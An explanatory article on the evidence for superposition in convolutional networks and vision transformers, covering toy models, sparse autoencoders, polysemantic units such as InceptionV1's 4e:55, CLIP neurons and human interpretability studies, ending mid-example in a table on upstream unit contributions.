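# Evidence of superposition in convolutional networks and vision transformers

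## What superposition means and what would show it in a vision model

Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer of an artificial neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has numbers to store them in. The properties share those numbers. Each has its own direction in the space of the layer's activations, and the directions overlap. Researchers took up the idea to explain why some single units in trained networks respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data do store information this way. The experimenters had chosen the properties in that data, so they could count them. There is no such list of properties for a network trained on photographs, so the evidence for superposition in image models is mostly indirect.

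A property that a network represents, such as a curve at one orientation or a dog's snout, is usually called a feature. No definition of the term settles every case. Elhage and colleagues use a working definition, which they admit is slightly circular: a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably give its own unit. The lack of a precise definition matters because superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and the number of features depends on what counts as one.

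### Activation vectors and their axes

A convolutional network slides small learned filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of values, called a channel, and a layer's output is a stack of these grids. The values of all the channels at one grid position form the activation vector for that position, and each entry of the vector is a unit. A layer with a 14-by-14 grid and 512 channels produces 196 activation vectors per image, each with 512 entries. The same filters run at every position, so a snout at the top left and a snout at the bottom right count as one feature. The number of features should therefore be compared with 512, the number of channels.

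A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a patch token. Most models also have a CLS token, which is a vector for the whole image, and some add register tokens, which hold extra global information. Each token has a residual stream, a vector that every layer updates by adding its output. Attention layers move information between tokens. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. They map its vector into a wider hidden layer, apply a nonlinear function to each hidden unit, or neuron, and map the result back. A "unit" in a vision transformer can therefore be an MLP neuron or a coordinate of the residual stream.

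The architecture treats the axes of these two kinds of unit differently. ReLU, the most common nonlinearity in convolutional networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It acts on each unit separately, so rotating the activation vectors before the ReLU and rotating them back afterwards gives a different result from applying the ReLU alone. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles out one set of axes. This gives training some incentive to align features with single units, but in their toy networks features often end up off the axes. MLP neurons also have a privileged basis, because their nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

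Nothing comparable acts on the coordinates of the residual stream. If every vector in the stream is rotated and the weights that write to it and read from it are adjusted to match, the transformer computes the same outputs as before. In theory, then, a coordinate is no more likely to carry a feature than a random direction is. In practice, some coordinates do stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) confirmed this, ruled out layer normalization and finite numerical precision as causes, and tentatively attributed it to the optimizer Adam, which rescales the training step for each parameter separately. The follow-up post *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* explains that rotating the parameters, training with plain stochastic gradient descent and then undoing the rotation produces the same model as training without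 the rotation, while doing this with Adam produces a different one.

That work concerned language models. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports a related result for images. Adam performs worse at training an image-classification transformer after random rotations of the parameter space, and the drop in performance is smaller for ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. This is evidence about training speed and does not measure which directions in a vision transformer carry features. It supports at most a weak privileged basis in the residual stream.

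### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has $m$ units and represents $n$ features, and suppose its activation vector is a weighted sum of fixed directions:

$$x = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots + a_n w_n$$

Here $w_i$ is the unit-length direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually orthogonal directions. Superposition occurs when the number of features $n$ exceeds $m$, so some directions must overlap. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of a large language model, similarly describes superposition as a layer of dimension $n$ linearly representing many more than $n$ features.

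It is easy to pack feature directions close together, but doing so is useful only if a later computation can still tell the features apart. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore define superposition as overlapping directions from which a single decoder can recover every feature's value to within a stated error. A layer can meet this definition with only a few overlapping features and many dimensions to spare, so they also measure the number of recoverable features per dimension. Here, superposition means that this number is above one.

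The simplest decoder takes the dot product of $x$ with the direction of the feature it wants. For feature $i$ it returns

$$w_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, a_j$$

The first term is the true value. The sum is interference, the false signal that the other active features add through their overlap with $w_i$.

With three features and two units, the directions can be spaced 120 degrees apart, as in $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $w_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the general situation with three colours in a two-dimensional space. The cosine between each pair of directions is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the two negative readouts into zeros, which leaves exactly the right values. The same holds for any one feature at any strength,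 so two units can carry three features without error as long as only one feature is present at a time.

The readouts fail when features are present at the same time. With the first and second both at strength 1, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. ReLU sets the −1 to zero, but the other two readouts are half their true values. If one of the two features is less than half as strong as the other, its readout is negative and ReLU sets that to zero as well. With all three present at equal strength, the directions cancel and the vector is (0, 0), so no decoder can distinguish this scene from one with none of the features.

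Some of the error comes from the decoder. If at most two of the three features occur together, every point in the plane lies in just one of the wedges between neighbouring directions, and a decoder that first finds the wedge can solve for both strengths exactly. The survey by Shi and colleagues centres on this dependence on the decoder. In their smallest case, two on-off features sit at opposite ends of a single dimension. As the features become rare, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all the variance of each, while the best linear decoder recovers at most half. Poor performance by a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

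### Why sparsity matters

A feature is sparse if it is rarely present. If each of the three features above occurs independently with probability 0.5, then 57 percent of the inputs that contain any feature contain two or more, and the shared code distorts most of what it represents. At probability 0.01, the figure is about one percent, so representing the third feature adds very little error.

Shi and colleagues make the same calculation for the two features on one dimension. If the dimension represents only one feature, the expected error is $p$, the probability that the other feature occurs. If the features share the dimension, the expected error is $2p^2$, because both readouts fail when both features occur and neither fails otherwise. Sharing gives a lower expected error whenever $p$ is below one half.

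Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small network trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, with a ReLU at the output. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposed pairs. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions, because any overlap between features adds to its error, whether the interference is positive or negative. With a ReLU, negative interference adds no error when only one feature is active. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference, though it slightly shrinks the true values.

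A plane also has unusually little room for nearly orthogonal directions. For $n$ directions in $m$ dimensions, the largest absolute overlap is at least $\sqrt{(n-m)/(m(n-1))}$. This bound is 0.5 for three directions in a plane, which the triangle attains, and about 0.04 for 4,096 directions in a layer of 512 channels. An arrangement that attains the bound may not exist, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. A wide layer is limited by how many features are active at once, because their small interferences add up. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* describes the regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

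Image features are plausibly sparse enough for superposition. Elhage and colleagues point out that most positions in a photograph contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog's head, and that high-level features should be rarer than low-level ones. They connect this to the observation that in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, the share of units that respond to unrelated features increases with depth. The toy model predicts this increase, but it could also have other causes.

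### Mixed units without superposition

Suppose two units represent two features along orthogonal directions, each rotated 45 degrees from the axes: $w_1 = (0.71, 0.71)$ and $w_2 = (-0.71, 0.71)$. The second unit's activation rises with either feature, while the first's rises with one and falls with the other. Anyone inspecting the units one at a time would call both polysemantic, the term for a unit that responds to several unrelated features. But the features are not in superposition, because there are only two of them in two dimensions, the dot product of their directions is zero, and each readout returns exactly the true value. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that a definition of superposition has to refer to feature directions. Unlike a unit's responses, the angle between two features does not depend on the choice of axes.

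A privileged basis discourages such a rotation during training, so the example applies less strongly to a layer that has one than to the residual stream, but it still applies to some extent. Shi and colleagues describe toy models by Lecomte and colleagues in which units mix features by accident, even though there are at least as many units as features. Random initialization can place several features on the same unit, and regularization or noise then keeps them there. An observer can also mistake one unfamiliar property for a mixture of familiar ones.

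*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that superposition does imply polysemantic neurons. If there are more features than units and every feature is represented, some unit must help represent more than one.

### Four separate claims

The word "superposition" often covers several statements that need different evidence. Four of them recur in work on image models:

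- (a) Single units respond to unrelated features.
- (b) Single features are distributed, meaning that a feature's direction has sizeable weight on several units.
- (c) The layer represents more features than it has dimensions.
- (d) Overlap between features causes interference, which the network tolerates or suppresses.

Small codes show how loosely these hang together.

| Code | (a) mixed units | (b) distributed features | (c) more features than dimensions | (d) interference |
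|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two orthogonal features, turned 45 degrees | yes | yes | no | no |
| Two features at opposite ends of one unit | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Two features 60 degrees apart in a plane, one on an axis | yes | one of the two | no | yes |
| Three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, one on an axis | yes | two of the three | yes | yes |

The usual evidence for claim (a) is that a unit's top-activating images, the dataset images to which it responds most strongly, fall into unrelated groups. Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found coherent patterns among the top images for random directions about as often as for trained neurons, so a coherent group of images is weak evidence that a unit represents anything. Top images can also hide a unit's weaker features. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, many units had one main feature with a large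 weight and others with small weights, and the top images for such a unit would all show the main feature. Better evidence comes from the unit's responses across its whole range of activation, or from images that contain only one of the suspected features and still activate the unit.

Claim (b) gains support if a weighted combination of units tracks a property more closely than the best single unit does, and if silencing any one of those units weakens the signal but doesn't eliminate it. Both (a) and (b) are much less informative in the residual stream than in a layer with a privileged basis, because even a random direction has weight on nearly every coordinate.

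Claim (c) is central to the hypothesis and the hardest to establish. It requires more than $m$ directions that each correspond to a different feature, and a decoder that recovers all of them at a stated accuracy. Mixtures of other features should not count as different features. If a layer had one direction for red and another for blue, a direction halfway between would respond best to purple, and a researcher could name endless intermediate shades without finding any information beyond those two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues raise the same concern about "cat plus car", which seems to be a mixture of two features rather than a feature itself. Evidence for (a) and (b) together does not establish (c). In a language-model study that Shi and colleagues discuss, a sum of three mixed neurons picked out one compound word almost perfectly. The researchers interpreted the pattern as superposition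 but did not try to show that there were more features than neurons.

If features interfere, as claim (d) holds, adding one feature to an input should shift the readout of an unrelated one by an amount predictable from their overlap, and errors should grow when the two occur together. Suppression of this interference should be visible in the weights. Elhage and colleagues found it there in a toy network trained to compute absolute values, where one neuron caused a feature to contribute to the wrong output and a second neuron reduced that output in just those cases.

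Adversarial examples, small changes to an input that flip a model's answer, are another route to (d), because an attacker can push on many slightly overlapping directions at once. In synthetic experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, as reported by Shi and colleagues, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded once the layer had as many dimensions as classes. The same group trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and narrowed a bottleneck before the output. The narrower the bottleneck, the more closely the pattern of attacks followed the pattern of overlap. However, the "features" in that measurement are the directions of the output classes, so the result concerns the network's last step and doesn't test the layers in between.

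### Sparse autoencoders

Testing any of this in a real network requires candidate directions. Principal component analysis and its relatives return at most $m$ of them, which assumes away the case of interest. Dictionary learning allows more. It looks for a large set of directions, called atoms, such that each activation vector is close to a combination of a few of them. The most common tool for the job is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of another network, one per image position or one per token. It approximates each vector as

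$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset, $d_i$ is atom $i$, of length one, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that atom is active. The atoms are guesses at the feature directions $w_i$ above, and the strengths are guesses at the $a_i$.

The SAE computes the strengths by multiplying $x$ by a learned matrix, adding a bias for each atom and applying a ReLU, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes. This is the same sort of decoder that worked on the triangle. Training then minimizes the squared distance between $x$ and its reconstruction plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$, which grows with the strengths. The length of the atoms has to be fixed, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by using long atoms and tiny strengths.

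The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate every strength. For a single atom whose true strength is $t$, the minimum of $(t - f)^2 + \lambda f$ lies at $f = t - \lambda/2$. A top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths for each vector, setting the others to zero. This removes the shrinkage, but it uses as many atoms for a patch of blank sky as for a crowded street. A variant called BatchTopK instead fixes the average number of atoms per vector across a batch, so individual vectors can use more or fewer.

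Three numbers describe the result. The expansion factor is the number of atoms divided by the number of dimensions, so 4,096 atoms for 512 channels give a factor of 8. L0 is the average number of atoms active per activation vector; the higher it is, the denser the code. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

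with $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction, $\bar{x}$ the average activation vector and the sums running over the data. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always returns the average.

Explained variance means little without L0. On the triangle, when features occur one at a time, a dictionary of three atoms along the three directions reaches an explained variance of 1 with a single atom per vector. The two ordinary axes of the plane also reconstruct every point perfectly, but they use two numbers for most points, so only sparsity favours the three true directions. A lower L0 is not always better, however. Shi and colleagues cite findings that atoms blend correlated features when too few are active, and form other degenerate mixtures when too many are.

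The researcher chooses the expansion factor before training, so it does not measure how many features the network has. Some atoms never become active. Shi and colleagues report that roughly 12 million of the 34 million atoms in one dictionary for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet were live. Even a live atom in an accurate dictionary need not match anything the network uses.

Many studies therefore add a behavioural score. They replace the original activation vector with the reconstruction, run the rest of the network, and compare the drop in performance with the drop caused by removing the vector's information altogether. Some studies remove that information by setting the vector to zero and others by substituting the average vector, so scores from the two methods are not comparable.

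## Single units that respond to unrelated images

The best-known polysemantic unit in an image model is channel 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, or 4e:55. The network, also known as GoogLeNet, was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. This supports claim (a) only if those images are unrelated. Cats and cars both have smooth outlines, for instance, and a unit that detected smooth outlines would represent a single feature.

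### Ruling out a shared property

AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI safety, explains how to test whether a unit that responds to cats and cars is detecting a shared property such as "sleekness". A sleekness unit should also respond to snakes and ferrets, so if only cats and cars activate the unit, sleekness is the wrong description. According to the site, researchers have run tests like this on similar units and found that only cats and cars activated them, but it does not name a specific experiment.

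Olah and colleagues rely on feature visualization, which starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation. A photograph of a car also contains a road and a sky, which may have nothing to do with the unit's response. The synthetic image contains mainly things that raised the activation, so it is evidence of what causes the unit to respond. One run tends to show only one kind of input that activates the unit, so *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a variant that produces several images at once and penalizes similarity between them. For 4e:55, this variant produced images of cats, foxes and cars.

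The details in these images suggest that the unit does not respond to a single property shared by cats and cars. Olah and colleagues point to cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. If sleekness alone activated the unit, the program would have been unlikely to draw whiskers. They also check dataset images, because real photographs can reveal a kind of input that the synthetic images missed.

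For other units, the same two checks do reveal a property shared by seemingly unrelated images. The simplest visualization of unit 143 in layer mixed4a looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Some of the more varied visualizations have no eyes, which suggests that the unit mostly responds to the texture of fur. Its top dataset images include a spoon whose texture and colour resemble dog fur. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows another texture unit that responds to turtle shells and fretted instruments, which may share a pattern of crossing lines.

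Visualization is a limited test. The penalty on resemblance rewards any difference between the images, so it can add details that aren't needed to activate the unit, such as stray eyes. People may also fail to recognize a property that the images share. *Zoom In* uses pictures as evidence for 4e:55 but gives no measured responses to control images such as snakes. The pictures make a shared property unlikely but don't rule it out.

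### Many views of one thing

A unit can respond to images that look nothing alike without mixing unrelated features. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) calls such units multifaceted and gives the example of the "grocery store" output unit in a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. This unit has to respond to rows of fruit, to a cashier and to a storefront seen from the parking lot, because ImageNet gives all of them the same label. Olah and colleagues treat polysemantic units as a special case of multifaceted units, in which the images are unrelated. Unit 4e:55 is polysemantic in this sense, but a unit that responds to dog heads in any pose is not, because its images all show the same kind of object.

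To show the facets separately, Nguyen and colleagues collected images that activate a unit and grouped them by the similarity of the network's activation vectors. They averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each group and started feature visualization from the blurry result instead of from noise. For the grocery store unit, this produced separate pictures of produce, the cashier's area and the storefront. They chose the number of groups by hand, usually ten, so ten pictures do not mean that a unit has ten facets. The starting image also does not always determine the result. In some hidden layers, starting images of a white photocopier and a truck both turned into the same yellow dog.

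Units in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the kind of object. Deeper units ignore more of the variation in an image, so their top images would become more varied even if every unit represented one feature. This could explain some of the reported increase in polysemantic units with depth.

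It can be hard to tell whether a unit detects one broad feature or several unrelated ones. The visualization of one unit in a late hidden layer looks like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver, and the unit's 15 top images also include whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it may detect "something underwater". The unit may instead be a true mixture, or their grouping may have been too coarse to separate the animals from the divers. They tried two methods that trace a unit's activation back to individual pixels, but neither settled the question. Control images could help here too, since an underwater unit should respond to an empty reef and much less to a turtle on a beach.

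### Units that follow a rule

Other units respond to a combination of concepts that a single label misses. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for short logical formulas that describe when a unit is active. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network that had learned to recognize scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. Their test images came with labels for every pixel, covering 1,105 concepts. They counted a unit as active at the 0.5 percent of pixels where its activation was highest and scored each formula by its overlap with those pixels:

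$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels where the unit is active and the formula is true}}{\text{pixels where at least one of the two holds}}$$

The search began with single concepts, joined them with AND, OR and NOT, and kept the ten best formulas at each step. For unit 106, the best single label was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts raised the score to 0.17 and described the unit as responding to sports fields other than football fields. Across all units, the average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten.

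Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen units. They judged 40 of them, or 31 percent, to be polysemantic because at least some of the concepts in the formula were unrelated. The other 88 had a meaningful description:

- Fifty responded to concepts with an obvious connection, such as different kinds of tower.
- Twenty-eight responded to a visual property that the labels did not name. One formula read "cradle OR bus OR fire escape", and the common property was vertical rails.
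- Ten responded to a narrower version of a concept, such as water that is not blue.

The vertical-rails unit would have looked polysemantic to anyone who read only the list of labels. The 31 percent may therefore include units that respond to images with a shared property the inspectors did not recognize. The true share could also be higher, because an average score of 0.099 leaves most of the units' strong activity unexplained and the method ignores weaker activity.

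Mixed units can affect a network's answers. One unit that contributes to the label "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Other networks did not consistently make this mistake, which suggests that it is specific to this model. The features may also be related, since igloos and clean rooms are both mostly white.

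### An automatic score for polysemanticity

Inspecting images by eye is slow, and two people may disagree about what counts as related. Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to automate the judgement in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They scored the channels in the last two stages (layer3 and layer4) of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18.

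For each unit, they found the 50 image positions with the highest activation and cut out the part of the image that could influence the unit there. They passed each patch through the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The encoder produced 512 numbers per patch, which were similar for patches with similar content. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide the 50 patches into two, three, four or five groups, kept the division with the best separation, and calculated three scores from it.

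The first, $S$, measures how well separated the clusters are. Let $a$ be a patch's average distance to the other patches in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The patch's silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

which is near 1 for a patch deep inside a well-separated cluster and near 0 for one on a boundary. $S$ is the average over all 50 patches. The second score, $Q$, measures how closely the clusters match the class labels of the source images, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match. The third, $D$, measures how clearly each cluster can be named. Gupta and Kumar compared the average vector of each cluster with 1,602 text prompts, took the similarity to the best prompt minus the similarity to the second best, and averaged over clusters.

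All three scores can be above zero by chance, so they compared each one with 20 scores from data meant to contain no real structure. This is the null calibration. If $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 20 comparison scores, the calibrated score is

$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S - \mu_S)/\sigma_S}}$$

and the same formula gives $\hat{Q}$ and $\hat{D}$. A value of 0.5 is the level expected by chance, and a value near 1 is far above it. The Polysemanticity Index is the product $\hat{S}\hat{Q}\hat{D}$, so a unit needs high values on all three to score well. A unit at chance on everything gets 0.125.

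The calibration works for $Q$, where Gupta and Kumar shuffled the cluster assignments. For $S$, they randomly rotated the CLIP vectors, which leaves the distance between every pair of patches unchanged. The clusters are therefore just as well separated after the rotation as before, so the comparison cannot show that they are better separated than chance would produce. $D$ is high when each cluster has a clear name, but it does not measure whether the names differ. Two clusters that both match "dog" could score well on $D$, and if they contain different breeds, $Q$ could be high too. A multifaceted unit could then be mistaken for a polysemantic one.

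Not every unit responds to unrelated images. Channel 1721 in layer4, which scored low, responds to dog faces, with small groups for different poses. The top patches for channel 1680, which scored high, are split about evenly between column-like structures and foliage.

The median unit in layer4 scored higher than three quarters of the units in layer3. Gupta and Kumar attribute this to superposition, with deeper layers packing complex concepts into fewer units. The measure could also explain part of the difference. The top-scoring layer3 units responded to textures and patterns such as fur, stripes and latticework, while those in layer4 responded to dog faces, car wheels and bird wings. The class labels and most of the text prompts are names of objects, so a unit that mixes two textures would tend to score lower than one that mixes two objects.

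Gupta and Kumar tested whether the clusters affect the units by replacing the patch that most activated each of ten high-scoring units in layer4. A different patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15 relative to the unit's usual range, while a patch from an unrelated unit lowered it. Placing the same-cluster patch elsewhere in the image barely changed the activation at the original position. These results show that the content of a cluster can activate the unit.

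However, swapping in a patch from the unit's other cluster also lowered the activation. Gupta and Kumar take this as a sign that the unit is tuned to particular prototypes. A unit that responds strongly to two unrelated things should stay active when one replaces the other, so the result does not directly support polysemanticity. The activation may also have dropped because the other cluster's patches activated the unit less strongly to begin with, or because they fitted badly into the surrounding image.

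The index is also unstable. Unit rankings based on 40 patches correlated at only 0.42 with rankings based on 50, and $D$ scores from another text encoder correlated at 0.21 with the originals. The index could help pick out units for closer inspection, but it can't reliably estimate how many units are polysemantic.

### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people could predict which images activate a single unit more. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new images activates it more. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. The study covered 767 units in nine models, and 30 people saw each unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which about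 76,000 passed the quality checks.

The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They included several convolutional networks and two vision transformers, trained on either about a million or 400 million images. Superposition was one reason to expect improvement in larger models. They have more units, so more features might each have their own unit.

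Scale did not improve participants' accuracy. When the example images were photographs, participants were right about 80 percent of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. They did no better on any of the newer models than on GoogLeNet, and slightly worse on the ConvNeXt and vision transformer models. Synthetic images from feature visualization were less useful than photographs for every model.

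This is weak evidence about superposition. A larger model may also represent more features, in which case its units could remain just as mixed. The task also does not measure polysemanticity directly. If the nine examples for 4e:55 include both cats and cars, a participant can correctly choose a new picture of a car without thinking that the unit is mixed. People may also do badly on a unit that represents one subtle texture.

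The average of 80 percent also depended on an easy version of the task, in which the two new images were the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the models with less extreme pairs. Accuracy dropped sharply even with images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and with synthetic examples participants were close to guessing. Units that people understood well on the easy task were not reliably understandable on the harder one. Because activations tapered off smoothly instead of forming separate peaks, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder images should reflect the same behaviour as the extreme ones.

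Participants' scores varied far more between units than between models, so a model's average can hide a group of units that nobody understands. If participants scored 90 percent on three quarters of a model's units and 50 percent, the level expected from guessing, on the rest, the average would still be 80 percent. Small differences between models could come from differences in the size of that group, even if their typical units were similar.

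Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would have cost about $25,000, which was impractical. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced an automatic score that correlates well with the human results. Its online supplement shows that the score reproduces the earlier ranking of models. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes automatic scores for how clear and how polysemantic a unit's examples look, checked against human judgements. On these measures, vision transformers and smaller, less accurate convolutional networks were usually less interpretable. This agrees with the 2023 results on transformers but suggests that larger convolutional networks may have some advantage.

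Some later work has studied learned directions instead of units. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated synthetic images for 100 directions from a sparse autoencoder. The experiment compared ways of producing the images and did not test whether the directions were clearer than units.

### Mixed units in CLIP

CLIP is trained on captioned images, which encourages it to connect images that look different but have similar meanings. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes units in CLIP's image encoder that make such connections. One responds both to Spider-Man imagery and to the word "spider". Others respond selectively to particular public figures or fictional characters. Such a unit is multifaceted and not polysemantic by the definition used here, because the images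 it responds to share a subject, even when they have almost no pixels in common, as with a photograph of a person and their written name.

It is less clear whether a unit that responds to associated things represents one feature or several. Spiders and Spider-Man, for example, share a name and a symbol, but a model that distinguishes animals from superheroes would have to treat them differently. The answer depends on how later layers use the unit's activation, which cannot be determined from the images that activate the unit most strongly.

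The organization of CLIP's units may also vary with depth. In the human tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, the two CLIP models were the only ones in which a unit's depth strongly predicted how well people understood it. The researchers suggest that training on very large datasets may make late layers easier to interpret and early layers harder.

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) looked for mixed units in a vision-transformer version of CLIP to explain why the model confuses which property belongs to which object. For example, it treats a red square and a green circle as partial matches for "a green square". They made 500 simple images with one to five objects in different shapes, colours and positions. For each unit, they counted how often each of 16 properties appeared in the 30 images that activated it most. Unit 563 in the 16th layer responded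 most strongly to circles, squares and the colour pink, and another unit to pink and black.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues see this as strong evidence of superposition, but there are reasons to doubt it. They recorded what each MLP layer adds to the residual stream instead of the layer's hidden neurons, and mixed responses are to be expected in the residual stream even without superposition. The 16 properties are also very few for describing what a model trained on photographs might represent. A unit that responds to pink circles and pink squares might represent something like a brightly coloured sign, which the test has no label for.

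They also compared how much two properties share units with how often CLIP's final output confuses them. The correlation was weak, as they acknowledge, and their measure does not capture sharing. For each unit, it adds the first property's fraction of the count to the second's. A unit whose count comes entirely from circles contributes as much to the score for circles and squares as a unit split evenly between them, so two properties with entirely separate units could get a high score.

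### What top images hide and exaggerate

Nearly all of these studies rely on images that activate a unit very strongly. As in the toy networks, such images can hide a unit's weaker features. In an early example from *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), a unit responds to flowers although none of its top nine images contains one. Another unit's top nine images all show human faces, but it also responds to the faces of cats and lions. Goh and colleagues noticed that some CLIP units behave differently at medium activations than at strong ones.

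Top images can also make a unit that detects one property look as if it detects several. The images show whole objects, and viewers tend to name the objects instead of the property they share, so a fur-texture unit can look like a unit for dogs and spoons. Clustering adds to the problem when it must return at least two groups, as it normally does in the Polysemanticity Index, because almost any set of 50 images can be divided somehow.

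Olah and colleagues studied curve-detecting units using more than the images that activated them most. Most photographs that moderately activated these units showed imperfect curves or curves at slightly different angles, as expected if each unit represents one feature. Drawn curves activated the units only near their preferred angle, and straight lines and sharp corners did not activate them strongly. The researchers still did not rule out a rare second cause of activation. Applying the same tests to unit 4e:55 would mean measuring all its responses to cats and cars in many poses, other animals, and other shiny objects.

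### Why mixed units do not reveal the number of features

The evidence supports claim (a). Some units respond to things for which researchers have found no plausible common property. Unit 4e:55 is the clearest example, but the share of such units is uncertain. The evidence does not establish claim (c), that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

Counting the different descriptions of units does not help show superposition, because the count depends on which descriptions are allowed. When Mu and Andreas gave each of their 512 units a single label, each label applied to 2.61 units on average, so there were about 200 different labels. The same 512 units all had different descriptions when formulas with ten concepts were allowed.

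Knowing how many features each unit responds to also doesn't show whether the layer uses superposition. Suppose that someone examines the 512 units one at a time and finds that each responds to exactly two unrelated features. If each feature activates only one unit, the layer represents 1,024 features and must use superposition. If each feature activates two units, there are only 512 features, and their directions can all be orthogonal, like the rotated pair in the earlier example.

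## How earlier layers feed a mixed unit, and how it can be split

The weights connecting a unit to the previous layer help explain where its mixture of features comes from. The images that activate the unit can show only that it mixes features. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues followed weights of this kind from a unit that detects only cars to units that respond to both cars and dogs.

### From a car detector to dog units

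The car detector is in layer mixed4c, somewhat past the middle of the network. It responds when earlier units detect windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. It feeds several units in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs, whereas Olah and colleagues had expected that layer to contain another pure car detector.

In this circuit, the network already had a separate car unit and mixed its signal with dog features one layer later. Mixed units would be hard to avoid if detecting cars and detecting dogs involved mostly the same steps, because the network might never separate the two. Here it had already separated out the car, so Olah and colleagues call the mixing "deliberate" in some sense. They suggest that it frees units for more important tasks, and that a later layer can still recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

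The circuit is good evidence that the network could separate the two features. The explanation that mixing saves units is more speculative, because Olah and colleagues neither measured how well later layers recover either feature nor counted the features in the layer where the mixing happens. The mixture could also be an accident of training, as in the toy models by Lecomte and colleagues.

Mixed units make a network's connections hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could "unfold" a network by replacing each mixed unit with several pure ones. Some later methods try to do this.

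### What drives the unit in each case

These methods all assume that if a unit responds to two unrelated features, different units in the previous layer should drive it in each case. Before any nonlinearity, a unit's activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, plus a bias. Each unit in the previous layer contributes its activation multiplied by its weight.

Suppose a unit receives input from four upstream units, which detect fur, snouts, wheels and sharp edges, and has no bias.

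| | Fur | Snout | Wheel | Edge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | |
| Upstream activations, dog image | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | |
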